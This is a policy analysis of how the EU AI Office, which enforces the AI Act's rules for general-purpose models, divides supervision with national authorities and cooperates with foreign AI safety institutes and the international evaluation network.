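# How the EU AI Office Should Cooperate with AI Safety Institutes and Other Regulators

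## The bodies involved and what each can do

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It also coordinates the Act's application across the 27 member states. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, gained the right to demand documents from these developers, obtain access to their models for testing, require corrective measures and impose fines. The foreign government teams that test the same models are mostly AI safety institutes, which study and test advanced AI but usually cannot compel a developer to do anything. In working with these institutes, its closest foreign counterparts, the Office can contribute legal authority and draw on the older institutes' technical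 experience and working relationships with the companies.

### The models and the rules

A general-purpose AI model can do many different jobs, and other firms can build it into their products. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. The legal definition, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. It excludes models that are still in research or prototyping and not yet on the market.

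Developers of the most capable of these models have extra duties because the models may pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Examples in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) include easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and disinformation at scale. Because this risk cannot be measured directly, the Act uses training computation as a proxy and presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not support it, and the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk. Legislators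 meant the threshold as a first attempt. Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, it should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplemented with capability benchmarks.

"Frontier AI", by contrast, is a policy term and not one of the Act's categories. Governments used it in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 for models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The models that meet this description change with every major release, while the EU threshold of 10^25 operations stays the same until it is amended. A model that crossed the threshold two years ago may therefore still carry the extra EU duties even though no institute would now test it as a frontier model. When the AI Office and a foreign institute discuss "the most advanced models", they may mean different models.

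An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, evaluators might give a model a series of hacking tasks in an isolated computer network and record how many it completes without help.

The Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*) is a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs from academia led the drafting, and more than a thousand stakeholders took part (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025, *Looking Ahead*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, but Meta did not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta must still meet the Act's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, signatories enjoy more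 trust, while other developers can expect more numerous and more detailed requests for information (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

### Four kinds of body

A regulator is a public body with legal power over firms. One with full powers can legally require information from firms, test their products, publish its findings, write or interpret binding rules, impose fines, and bar products from the market. The AI Office comes close to this, but it is not a separate agency. It is part of a Commission department, the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology. Its staff investigate, evaluate, and help prepare decisions, but the Commission decides whether to impose a fine. The member states have their own regulators for the AI Act, mainly for products that use AI rather than the underlying models.

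A technical institute can test models, publish results and write guidance, but developers are free to ignore the guidance. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) examined the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that each was a technical body inside government, with a mandate specifically for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Such an institute sees an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, so after publishing a damning result it has to ask the same company for access to the next model. The paper records the criticism that the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

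The AI Office is partly a regulator and partly a safety institute. Araujo and colleagues distinguish it from the first institutes because its mandate is much broader and stronger, but they also list the ways in which it does an institute's work. It has a unit for AI safety, treats evaluation of general-purpose models as a core activity, and represents the EU at meetings of the institutes. This dual role both helps and complicates cooperation. The Office's technical staff can talk to British or Japanese evaluators as colleagues, but anything they learn may be relevant to an investigation elsewhere in the Office.

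A network of institutes has no power over developers. Governments use the current one, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to develop shared approaches to testing. What they agree on takes effect in a member's jurisdiction only when that member applies it.

Standards bodies write technical specifications, usually by consensus in committees where industry has a large presence. In Europe, the relevant committee is CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European standards organisations' joint committee on AI. It cannot fine or inspect anyone, but it has influence because a firm that follows a standard the EU has formally accepted is presumed to comply with the legal duties that standard covers. Delays in writing standards can therefore hold up the law. When legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026, they gave the late preparation of standards for high-risk AI systems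 as one of their reasons, in the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

### How the bodies arose

In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to focus on the most advanced models, and in September it renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November, the month it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, the first of its kind. The United States announced its own institute the same month. The governments at Bletchley declared that the capabilities of frontier models were poorly understood and therefore hard to predict, and they singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of concern. A team able to measure those capabilities was a natural response. Araujo and colleagues argue for keeping such a team separate from existing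 agencies because, although health or transport authorities can deal with AI in their own fields, the most advanced models change so quickly that governments need specialists to keep up.

The EU came to AI safety through legislation. Parliament and Council reached political agreement on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, and the Commission began preparing to enforce it before it was formally adopted. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created the Office and took effect on 21 February. It gave the Office a regulator's tasks, such as investigating possible infringements, as well as tasks typical of an AI safety institute, such as developing tools and benchmarks for evaluating models.

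Under Article 7 of that decision, the Office contributes to the Commission's cooperation with countries outside the EU and with international organisations. It is to advocate responsible stewardship of AI, promote the Union's approach, contribute to cooperation on AI regulation and governance, and help carry out international agreements. Other parts of the decision require it to do so in coordination with the member states and in line with Union positions, and do not change the role of the EU's diplomatic service. The Office therefore has a clear mandate to work with foreign bodies but does not conduct its own foreign policy. Article 7 contains nothing on exchanging test results or confidential files.

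Japan founded its institute in February 2024. At the second summit, held in Seoul that May, ten countries and the EU signed a non-binding statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety, with the ambition of linking the institutes. The Network followed in November. By then, Singapore had designated an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre, as its institute, and Canada had announced funding for one.

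Two of the founding institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February, and the American one later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Thurnherr and colleagues observe that there was less discussion of safety at the Paris summit in February 2025, and that Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing statement, which many EU member states signed. The British institute's lack of powers has become a political question. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as proceeding carefully while calls for regulation grow.

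### Enforcement powers and staff since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but for a year the Office could only engage with developers informally. Since 2 August 2026 it can enforce them in the steps that Christoph sets out. The Office can first demand documents and information (Article 91). If those are insufficient, or if the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or through appointed experts, and the developer must give access (Article 92). If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to comply or reduce the risk, and in the extreme case to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). Before requiring any of these measures, it may open a structured dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments offered there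 binding.

These powers are backed by fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3 percent at more than €9 billion. He also points out that the Commission imposes these fines directly. National authorities enforce the EU's data protection law, and some of them have been criticized for having too few resources and applying the law unevenly.

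It is less certain whether the Office has enough staff to use these powers, and the published figures differ. In May 2024 the Commission promised more than 140 staff by the time the Office began work on 16 June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The Office's own web page, the European Commission's *European AI Office*, gives a lower figure of more than 125. Before the new powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that she counted over 40 people in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The most recent and precise figures come from a Commission official who told Soares in July 2026 that the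 Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 people in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Those two teams matter most here and make up about half of the Office.

According to Soares, the Commission has proposed 38 additional posts for the Office's new enforcement tasks, and the allocation depends on the EU's 2027 budget procedure. An Associated Press report that KIRO 7 carried on the eve of enforcement said, less exactly, that the EU was already expanding the Office by 38 people. The safety team also has 38 people at present, which seems to be a coincidence. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* described an earlier plan for 53 new staff.

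Outsiders have asked for many more staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone. The think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Both estimates predate the first case under the new powers, so they are guesses about the workload. Still, 72 people is a small staff for supervising every general-purpose model on the European market. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that only about 35 work on enforcement, and sensibly concluded that they should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

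Hiring is a problem as well as headcount. Transformer found that at least two of the Office's staff had left for the British institute in 2025. It also compared the two bodies' starting funds, which were £100 million for the institute and €46.5 million for the Office. This comparison somewhat overstates the British advantage, because Araujo and colleagues list the British sum as money to last until 2030 and the European one as set-up funding. But the Office still competes for the same few specialists as the institutes it wants to work with.

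The table compares the Office with five institutes. All figures except the Office's staff count date from 2024 or earlier and give only a rough idea of scale.

| Body | Legal basis | Powers over developers | Route to models | Staff or budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU) | Commission decision of January 2024; AI Act | Demand information, evaluate, require measures up to withdrawal; the Commission can fine | Legal request, with fines for refusal; informal cooperation | 145 staff in July 2026, according to Soares; €46.5 million at the start |
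| UK AISI | Government decision, no statute of its own | None | Developers' consent | £100 million until 2030, according to Araujo and colleagues |
| CAISI (US) | Executive decision; part of the Department of Commerce | None | Developers' consent | $10 million for its predecessor in 2024/2025 |
| Japan's institute | Government decision of February 2024 | None | Developers' consent, or openly available models | No clear figure |
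| Singapore's institute | Government designation of an existing centre | None | Developers' consent, or openly available models | $37 million for the centre in 2022, before its designation |
| Canada's institute | Government decision of 2024 | None | Developers' consent, or openly available models | C$50 million, announced in April 2024 |

### Four levels of engagement

In March 2025, Thurnherr and colleagues examined how closely the AI Office and UK AISI should work together. They proposed choosing among four levels of engagement for each task.

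The closest form of cooperation is collaboration, in which staff of both institutions work together on a common problem. It suits matters that involve little sensitive information, especially when neither institution has the capacity to solve the problem alone, when time is short, or when the two sets of results must be fully compatible. The brief's example is joint testing of models already on the market.

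In coordination, each institution keeps its own work but adapts it to the other's, so that their results are compatible and neither repeats work needlessly. This makes sense when one side has a specialised skill that would advance the shared aim and the risks to confidentiality and national security are low. For instance, the two bodies could agree on who evaluates which systems. Thurnherr and colleagues imagine the British institute leading on new evaluation methods while the AI Office works on standardising such methods and fitting them into a regulatory process. They warn that specialisation helps only if both sides can use the results, and that a test reflecting one government's political priorities may be of little use to the other.

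Communication is a less demanding form of cooperation, in which one institution informs the other without expecting it to act differently. It is appropriate when both gain from a common body of evidence and the information is not very sensitive. The brief's main example is incident reporting. Because the two sides may define an incident differently, the brief suggests sending the reports with a guide to interpreting them.

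The remaining option is separation, in which each institution acts alone. Thurnherr and colleagues give three reasons for it. The information may be secret or proprietary, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Joint work may take more time and money than it is worth. The two governments may also want different things, such as different levels of tolerable risk. Their example of separation is testing unreleased models for threats to national security.

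The scheme is useful because it breaks large tasks into parts. "Evaluation" appears at all four levels in the brief, from joint tests of released models down to separate tests that need secret information. The scheme's weakness is how it treats sensitive information. Every form of cooperation in it presupposes that the information involved is fairly harmless, which pushes the most dangerous capabilities, and the period before release when a warning would help most, towards separation. Yet UK AISI and its American counterpart had already tested models together before release, and the brief cites those tests as a precedent for joint testing with the AI Office. Sensitive information evidently does not rule out close cooperation between two institutes that trust each other and have the developer's consent. It is harder to say whether the same holds when one partner can fine the developer, and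 the brief does little more than note that the AI Office is a regulator.

Thurnherr and colleagues made their comparison in March 2025, before the AI Office had enforcement powers or had run its first technical tests. At the time, UK AISI had evaluated 16 models and the Office none, and the Office was still looking for a lead scientific adviser. It has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, and can call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office is therefore a better technical partner than it was then, but cooperating with it is now more awkward legally because it can hold documents that a developer surrendered under threat of a fine. A developer that voluntarily shows a model to UK AISI also has a new reason to ask what the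 Office will be told about it.

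## Who supervises what inside the European Union

A foreign institute that finds a fault in an AI product has to know which European authority can act on it. That depends on whether the fault lies in a model or in a system. A model is the trained program that produces text, images or code, while a system is the product that people use, such as a chatbot or software that ranks job applicants. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. Authorities in the 27 member states supervise most systems, but in August 2026 the AI Office took over supervision of a large group of these systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls this a "hybrid enforcement model".

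The Act also distinguishes between the provider, the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. The two can have different supervisors even for the same product.

### General-purpose models

Article 88 of the AI Act, as reproduced by activemind.legal, gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the duties of general-purpose model developers, a task the Commission entrusts to the AI Office. A French authority therefore cannot open its own case over how Paris-based Mistral tested a model. It can ask the Commission to use its powers where that is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own tasks, but Article 88 sets no deadline for an answer. The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the article unchanged.

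The Commission has begun to use this position. According to a Rapporteur report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their security and risk assessment.

The Scientific Panel can also draw the Commission's attention to a model. Article 68 of the Act provides for the panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets its working rules. Its most important instrument is the qualified alert. Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* allows the panel to send one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that it meets the Act's conditions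 for a model with systemic risk. The panel could therefore flag a powerful model whose developer had not declared that it met those conditions.

The alert must name a contact point at the developer and describe the facts and reasons. It can include whatever else the panel considers relevant, including, according to DATUREX's copy of the article, information that the experts gathered on their own initiative. A foreign institute cannot issue an alert, but the panel could apparently base one on an institute's published results. The Commission does not have to act on an alert. After informing the AI Board (the committee of member states), it "may" use its powers to assess the matter. The Office must then tell the Board what measures it takes.

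### What the Omnibus moved to the AI Office

The original Act already gave the AI Office powers to "monitor and supervise" an AI system when the same company had developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*). It did not exclude national authorities. Whether to go further was still a political question in the spring of 2026. A Council paper published by Table.Briefings (2026) lists the division of competences as one of five topics for negotiators from Parliament and the Council on 28 April.

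The final text, in the European Commission's *Article 75*, makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two groups of systems. This took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

One group consists of systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Omnibus added systems whose model was developed by another company in the same corporate group, so a developer cannot change its supervisor by moving its chatbot to a subsidiary. The other group is new and covers any system, whoever developed its model, that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

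In both groups, the AI Office supervises the provider. It supervises a deployer only if that deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. National authorities therefore supervise a law firm that uses ChatGPT to draft contracts, while the AI Office supervises OpenAI as the chatbot's provider.

There are four exceptions, and AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, confirms that national authorities supervise the systems they cover:

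- systems related to products under the EU product laws that the Act lists in Annex I, such as medical devices;
- high-risk systems for critical infrastructure;
- systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)";
- high-risk systems for the administration of justice.

The third exception is poorly worded. Article 74(6) concerns only financial institutions, so read literally, the exception would not cover police and border authorities at all. Legislators presumably meant the condition to apply only to banks and insurers. The exception also depends on who provides the system. If a model developer sells a finished system to a police force or a bank, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the customer.

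All four exceptions apply only to systems whose provider also made the model, and none applies to the platform group. As the article is worded, the AI Office would therefore supervise even a medical tool if a company built it into a very large search engine.

| What is supervised | Supervisor | Basis in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Commission, through the AI Office | Article 88 |
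| Systems from the model's own developer or its corporate group | AI Office, with four exceptions | Article 75(1)(a) |
| Systems in very large online platforms and search engines | AI Office | Article 75(1)(b) |
| Most systems built on another company's model | National market surveillance authorities | Article 74 |
| High-risk systems that banks and insurers use for financial services | National financial supervisors | Article 74(6) |
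| Most high-risk systems for policing, migration, courts and elections | Data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies | Article 74(8) |
| Systems of the EU's own institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor | Article 74(9) |

Articles 75a to 75d, which the European Parliament and Council added, give the AI Office powers to supervise the systems in its remit. It can order access to a system, inspect business premises in the EU, make a company's commitments binding and impose fines. It can also impose daily penalty payments on a company that refuses to cooperate, up to 5 percent of average daily income or worldwide turnover. It must publish its decisions on commitments and on breaches. The Office is also responsible for assessing high-risk systems in its remit that need an outside assessment before sale, but the Commission has to entrust the work to notified bodies, the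 testing organisations that member states have approved.

For platforms, two sets of Commission staff now have an interest in the same system. According to Recital 32 of the Omnibus, the risk assessments and audits that platforms already carry out under the Digital Services Act are the starting point, but the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. Even within the Commission, officials can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

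### National authorities and the AI Board

Article 70 requires each member state to name its own authorities. Under Recital 153, these must include at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products on the market, and at least one notifying authority, which approves testing organisations. Governments may choose any public body for these roles. Each state also has a single point of contact for the public and for authorities elsewhere in the Union.

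For many systems, the Act assigns supervision to regulators that already know the sector. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the authority that checks medical devices normally checks the AI in them too, and financial supervisors do the same for banks. Market surveillance authorities can demand full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data its provider used to train and test it. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and have exhausted tests based on the documentation or found them insufficient.

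These powers apply to AI systems, and none of them lets a national authority demand a general-purpose model's files directly from a developer that only supplied the model. The authority needs the AI Office's help to get those files.

The AI Board brings the authorities together, with one representative from each member state under Article 65 of the AI Act. The AI Office attends without a vote, but it provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda, which gives it considerable influence over what the Board discusses. A standing sub-group for market surveillance lets national authorities compare their cases. Under Article 66, the Board advises and assists the Commission and the member states, including on international matters.

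The Board cannot investigate or fine anyone, but its opinions have some influence on the supervision of models. The Commission must take "utmost account" of them when it decides whether a code of practice adequately covers developers' duties. The Board's leadership is also about to become more stable. The Irish presidency of the Council chaired the Board's meeting of 18 November 2026, and each Council presidency lasts six months. Uuk reports that at this meeting the Board endorsed rules for an elected chair who serves for two years.

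### A developer's own chatbot

Suppose people in Spain complain about an American developer's chatbot, which runs on the developer's own model and seems to manipulate vulnerable users. The AI Office investigates both the model and the chatbot. It can demand the model's documentation under its powers over general-purpose models, and the chatbot's under Article 75a. For the chatbot, it can send a simple request or adopt a binding decision. The company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct.

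The Spanish authority cannot investigate the developer on its own. If it has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach, it can ask the AI Office, through Spain's single point of contact, to assess the matter. The request must name the company, describe the facts and cite the provisions at issue. The Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. If it opens a case, it must keep the Spanish contact point informed of major developments and the outcome, without sharing confidential information.

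So Spain may learn little about the evidence. When the AI Office demands information, it sends a copy of the request to the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based. If that country is Ireland, the Spanish authority is not told of the request. Spain would learn more if its own experts joined the investigation, which the Omnibus allows if their authority consents. The Office must also notify the national authorities concerned before it restricts the chatbot or takes it off their markets.

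An older paragraph, Article 75(2), complicates this case. It covers general-purpose systems that people can use directly for a high-risk purpose, such as a chatbot that recruiters use to rank applicants. When national authorities suspect that such a system breaks the rules, they must cooperate with the AI Office on "compliance evaluations". The Omnibus did not reconcile this paragraph with the Office's new exclusive competence. The most plausible reading is that the national authority helps with the evaluation and the Office decides what to do about the developer.

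### A German firm's hiring tool

A German software company licenses a model from another company and uses it to build a tool for ranking applicants. The German market surveillance authority investigates the tool because the model and the tool come from unrelated companies. It can demand the tool's documentation and data from the German company. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, can obtain the information they need through the same authority.

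The model's documentation is harder for the authority to get. The German firm should have some of it, because the Act requires the supplier of a model and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. If this is not enough, and the authority cannot finish its investigation despite "all appropriate efforts", it can send a reasoned request to the AI Office under Article 75(3). The Office then enforces access and must supply, within 30 days, any information it considers relevant to whether the tool complies. The authority must keep this information confidential.

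This gives the German authority a better claim to documents than the Spanish authority has in the chatbot case. The difference makes sense, since only the German authority has to decide a case itself. But the AI Office still decides what is relevant, and an authority that has never seen a model's test records may struggle to argue that something is missing.

Under Article 89, the German firm can itself complain to the Commission that the model's developer has broken its duties, as can any company that builds on a general-purpose model. The Commission opened a channel for these complaints on 31 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

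Much of this case is hypothetical for now, because the duties for high-risk hiring tools apply only from 2 December 2027. A tool that reached the market before that date does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. Until December 2027, the German authority can enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules against the firm, but not the requirements on risk management or data quality that would be central to a discrimination case.

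### A bank and a flawed model

Suppose a bank uses another company's model to build a system that assesses loan applications. After an update to the model, the system starts rejecting creditworthy applicants. The national financial supervisor investigates the bank, unless the member state has chosen another authority. If the bank belongs to the euro area's common supervisory system, the supervisor should also tell the European Central Bank (ECB) about anything relevant to the ECB's work, such as evidence that many lenders depend on the same faulty model.

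The supervisor can require the bank to correct the system or stop using it. To trace the fault into the model, it asks the AI Office for the developer's information, with the same 30-day limit as for the hiring tool. To have the model itself corrected, it must ask the Commission to use its powers under Article 88, and no time limit applies. The four-month limit for the chatbot covers only systems that the AI Office supervises.

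The larger difficulty is that the developer may not have broken any rule. The Commission can use its powers over models only to enforce developers' duties and address systemic risks, and a fault that makes one bank's loan decisions unfair could fall outside both. The supervisor could then stop the bank from using the model, but no regulator could force the developer to repair it, and the bank would have to rely on its contract.

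If similar systems pose a serious risk in two or more member states, those states' authorities can propose a joint investigation among themselves or with the Commission, and the AI Office helps coordinate it. This is probably the best legal basis for dealing with a fault that reaches many companies through one supplier, although it still leads to action against the systems and not the model.

### How ready the national authorities are

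Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council still gave the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities" as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The recitals don't give the number of countries that were late. The rules for hiring, credit and similar uses moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Each member state now has until 2 August 2027 to have at least one regulatory sandbox running, where companies can test new systems under supervision.

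Late standards also contributed to the delay, so the new dates only partly reflect national readiness. Some authorities are clearly at work. At the Board's November meeting, member states shared their experience of market surveillance and of enforcing the bans.

Weak national authorities would also hamper the AI Office. Requests about a chatbot go through national single points of contact, so a member state without a working one has no proper channel for them. The Office may need local officials for inspections, and local police if a company resists. A foreign institute with a finding about an AI system used in hospitals or hiring can expect the quality of the response to vary by country at least until the end of 2027.

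### Central or national supervision

Expertise is the best reason for supervising the most capable models centrally. Twenty-seven national teams would compete with the AI Office for the same few specialists, and most would see too few cases to become good at the work. Central supervision also spares a developer from explaining one model to 27 authorities that might reach different conclusions. Such differences are a realistic worry because national authorities have enforced EU data protection law unevenly.

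But the Omnibus now requires the AI Office, whose staff was already small for supervising models, to supervise the developers' own chatbots and the AI in large platforms as well. The European Parliament and Council wrote into the Act that the Office is to receive "adequate resources", subject to the EU's budget procedure, but they did not name a sum. Because the Office's competence is exclusive, no national authority can step in if a case waits too long. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others point out that the most demanding duties for models rest on the developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

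National authorities can carry out inspections for the Office, and the Office can recover the full cost of its work on a case from a company that broke the rules. These provisions make up for some of the resources the Office lacks, but they don't give it more people who can test a frontier model.

Supporters of national roles can argue that national authorities are closer to the people and places involved. Complaints usually arrive in the local language, and inspections happen on site and may need a national judge's authorisation. Proximity matters less for an online chatbot, since the AI Office can examine much of the evidence remotely and call on local officials for the rest. It matters more for hiring tools, where the harm often depends on how an employer uses the results, and the Act leaves those employers under national supervision.

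Sector knowledge is an even better argument. A bank supervisor knows how lenders set credit limits and what they report, which an AI specialist in Brussels would take years to learn. The exceptions in the Omnibus mostly account for this. The platform group is the weak point because no exception applies there, however specialised the system is.

Under the EU treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and national security agencies hold secret information about cyberattacks and weapons that the AI Office may never see. This information would improve tests of the most dangerous capabilities, but it is not in itself a reason for member states to supervise models themselves. An agency that discovered a threat in a model would still need someone with power over its developer, and 27 separate bans or demands would be slower and easier to play off against each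 other. The Office therefore needs a reliable way to receive warnings from these agencies. Article 88 gives the right to request action only to market surveillance authorities, so an intelligence agency would have to go through one of them or use informal contacts.

### Who speaks for the EU abroad

Under the treaties, the Commission represents the Union abroad, except in foreign and security policy. The AI Office does the Commission's technical work with foreign bodies. At the political level, Virkkunen said that Brussels was pursuing global AI rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to a Financial Times report cited by Uuk. Member states keep their own foreign relations and research bodies, so both the Commission and France are members of the Network of AI safety institutes.

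A foreign institute should not treat the seats held by France and the AI Office as interchangeable. France can offer test methods, staff and knowledge from its national agencies, but it has no power over general-purpose models under the AI Act and cannot say what the Commission will do with a finding. The AI Office can speak with authority on the supervision of general-purpose models, but it cannot promise that a German authority will take a hiring tool off the market or that a bank supervisor will accept a particular test.

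A finding about a model should therefore go to the AI Office, even when a French evaluator made it with a foreign partner. A finding about a system should go to whoever supervises that system, and the Office can help a foreign institute identify the right national contact. This help would require few resources and would give partners a single point of entry, which the division of powers does not provide.

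With separate seats in the Network, the Commission and France could also take different positions, for example on how to measure a dangerous capability. The Board can advise the Commission on this, but its advice binds neither the Commission nor France. Article 65 lets the Board create temporary sub-groups on specific issues and invite other national bodies and experts to its meetings. Before a Network meeting, the Commission, France and other interested member states could use such a sub-group to compare their views and agree on who will present results. They could leave technical disagreements open where the evidence does not settle them.

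## The international network of institutes and the AI Office's place in it

The AI Office works with most of its foreign counterparts through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their experts compare methods for testing advanced AI, sometimes run tests together, and publish advice. The Network is not based on a treaty and cannot make binding decisions or enforce anything.

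### What the members agreed to do

At a technical dialogue after the Seoul summit, the AI Office and the US institute repeated their shared ambition to develop the Network, according to NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI. Instead of creating a separate safety institute for the purpose, the EU announced that the AI Office would fill that role, according to *The Paris Summit*, an analysis from the European Policy Centre in Brussels.

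The network's members differ slightly from the governments that signed the Seoul statement. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) noted that Kenya had joined and that Germany and Italy would take part only through the EU.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, adopted its mission statement in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The members describe themselves in it as "technical organisations" and the Network as a forum for their expertise. They chose four areas of work:

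- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, with members sharing the most relevant results;
- testing, which may include joint exercises and sharing the results of members' own evaluations;
- guidance, meaning shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test;
- inclusion of countries in every region and at every level of development, through shared information and tools.

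The wording commits the members to little. Each of the four items begins with "We plan" and contains "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and the members promise to act only "in line with our mandates". No institute can use this text to demand a test result from another. That suits the AI Office, which can take part without giving up its enforcement role or opening its case files, but it also means the Office cannot demand information from the British or American institute.

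### The change of name in December 2025

In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and removed "safety" from the Network's name. The UK became Network Coordinator at the same time, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The membership stayed the same.

A favourable reading is that the members settled on the work they could still agree on. Two governments may disagree about whether frontier AI needs regulation and still agree that a test result should come with an estimate of its uncertainty. Adan and colleagues had recommended a similar limit a year earlier, arguing that the Network should not address how much risk is acceptable because that is more a question of values than of evidence. The narrower programme also produced a list of agreed practices in February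 2026 and a first best-practice document in July. The United States stayed in the Network, although its government had turned against the language of safety.

The less favourable reading is that the members retreated from safety. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. The change also fits an American pattern. The US institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, and in 2026 NIST dropped the word from the name of its AI consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes this as part of a continuing shift under President Trump. Yet some safety work continues under the consortium's new name, since one of its six new task groups deals with chemical and biological security.

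The Network's programme is better evidence of its priorities than its name. In 2024 the members wrote of minimising harm and of "potential global risks". According to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024), the agenda of their first meeting included harmful synthetic content, such as child sexual abuse material, and a joint statement on risk assessment. By February 2026 the members had not agreed whether evaluations should use risk models. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* defines a risk model as a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real-world harm. The Network, now abbreviated to NAAIMES, then published *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026). The document does not cover the interpretation of results, although the Network's mission statement had promised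 shared approaches to it. It also omits tests of safeguards and of how models tend to behave.

These facts suggest that the Network's mandate has been narrowed rather than abandoned. NAAIMES leaves open the possibility of covering the missing kinds of test later, and the members have chosen AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, as their next subject. But the Network no longer gives governments much help in deciding which results should worry them. The AI Office will have to decide that itself, because the AI Act makes it responsible for judging systemic risk.

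### American aims

According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI participates in the Network to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in its discussions. In the June 2025 statement renaming the US institute CAISI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technologies by foreign governments.

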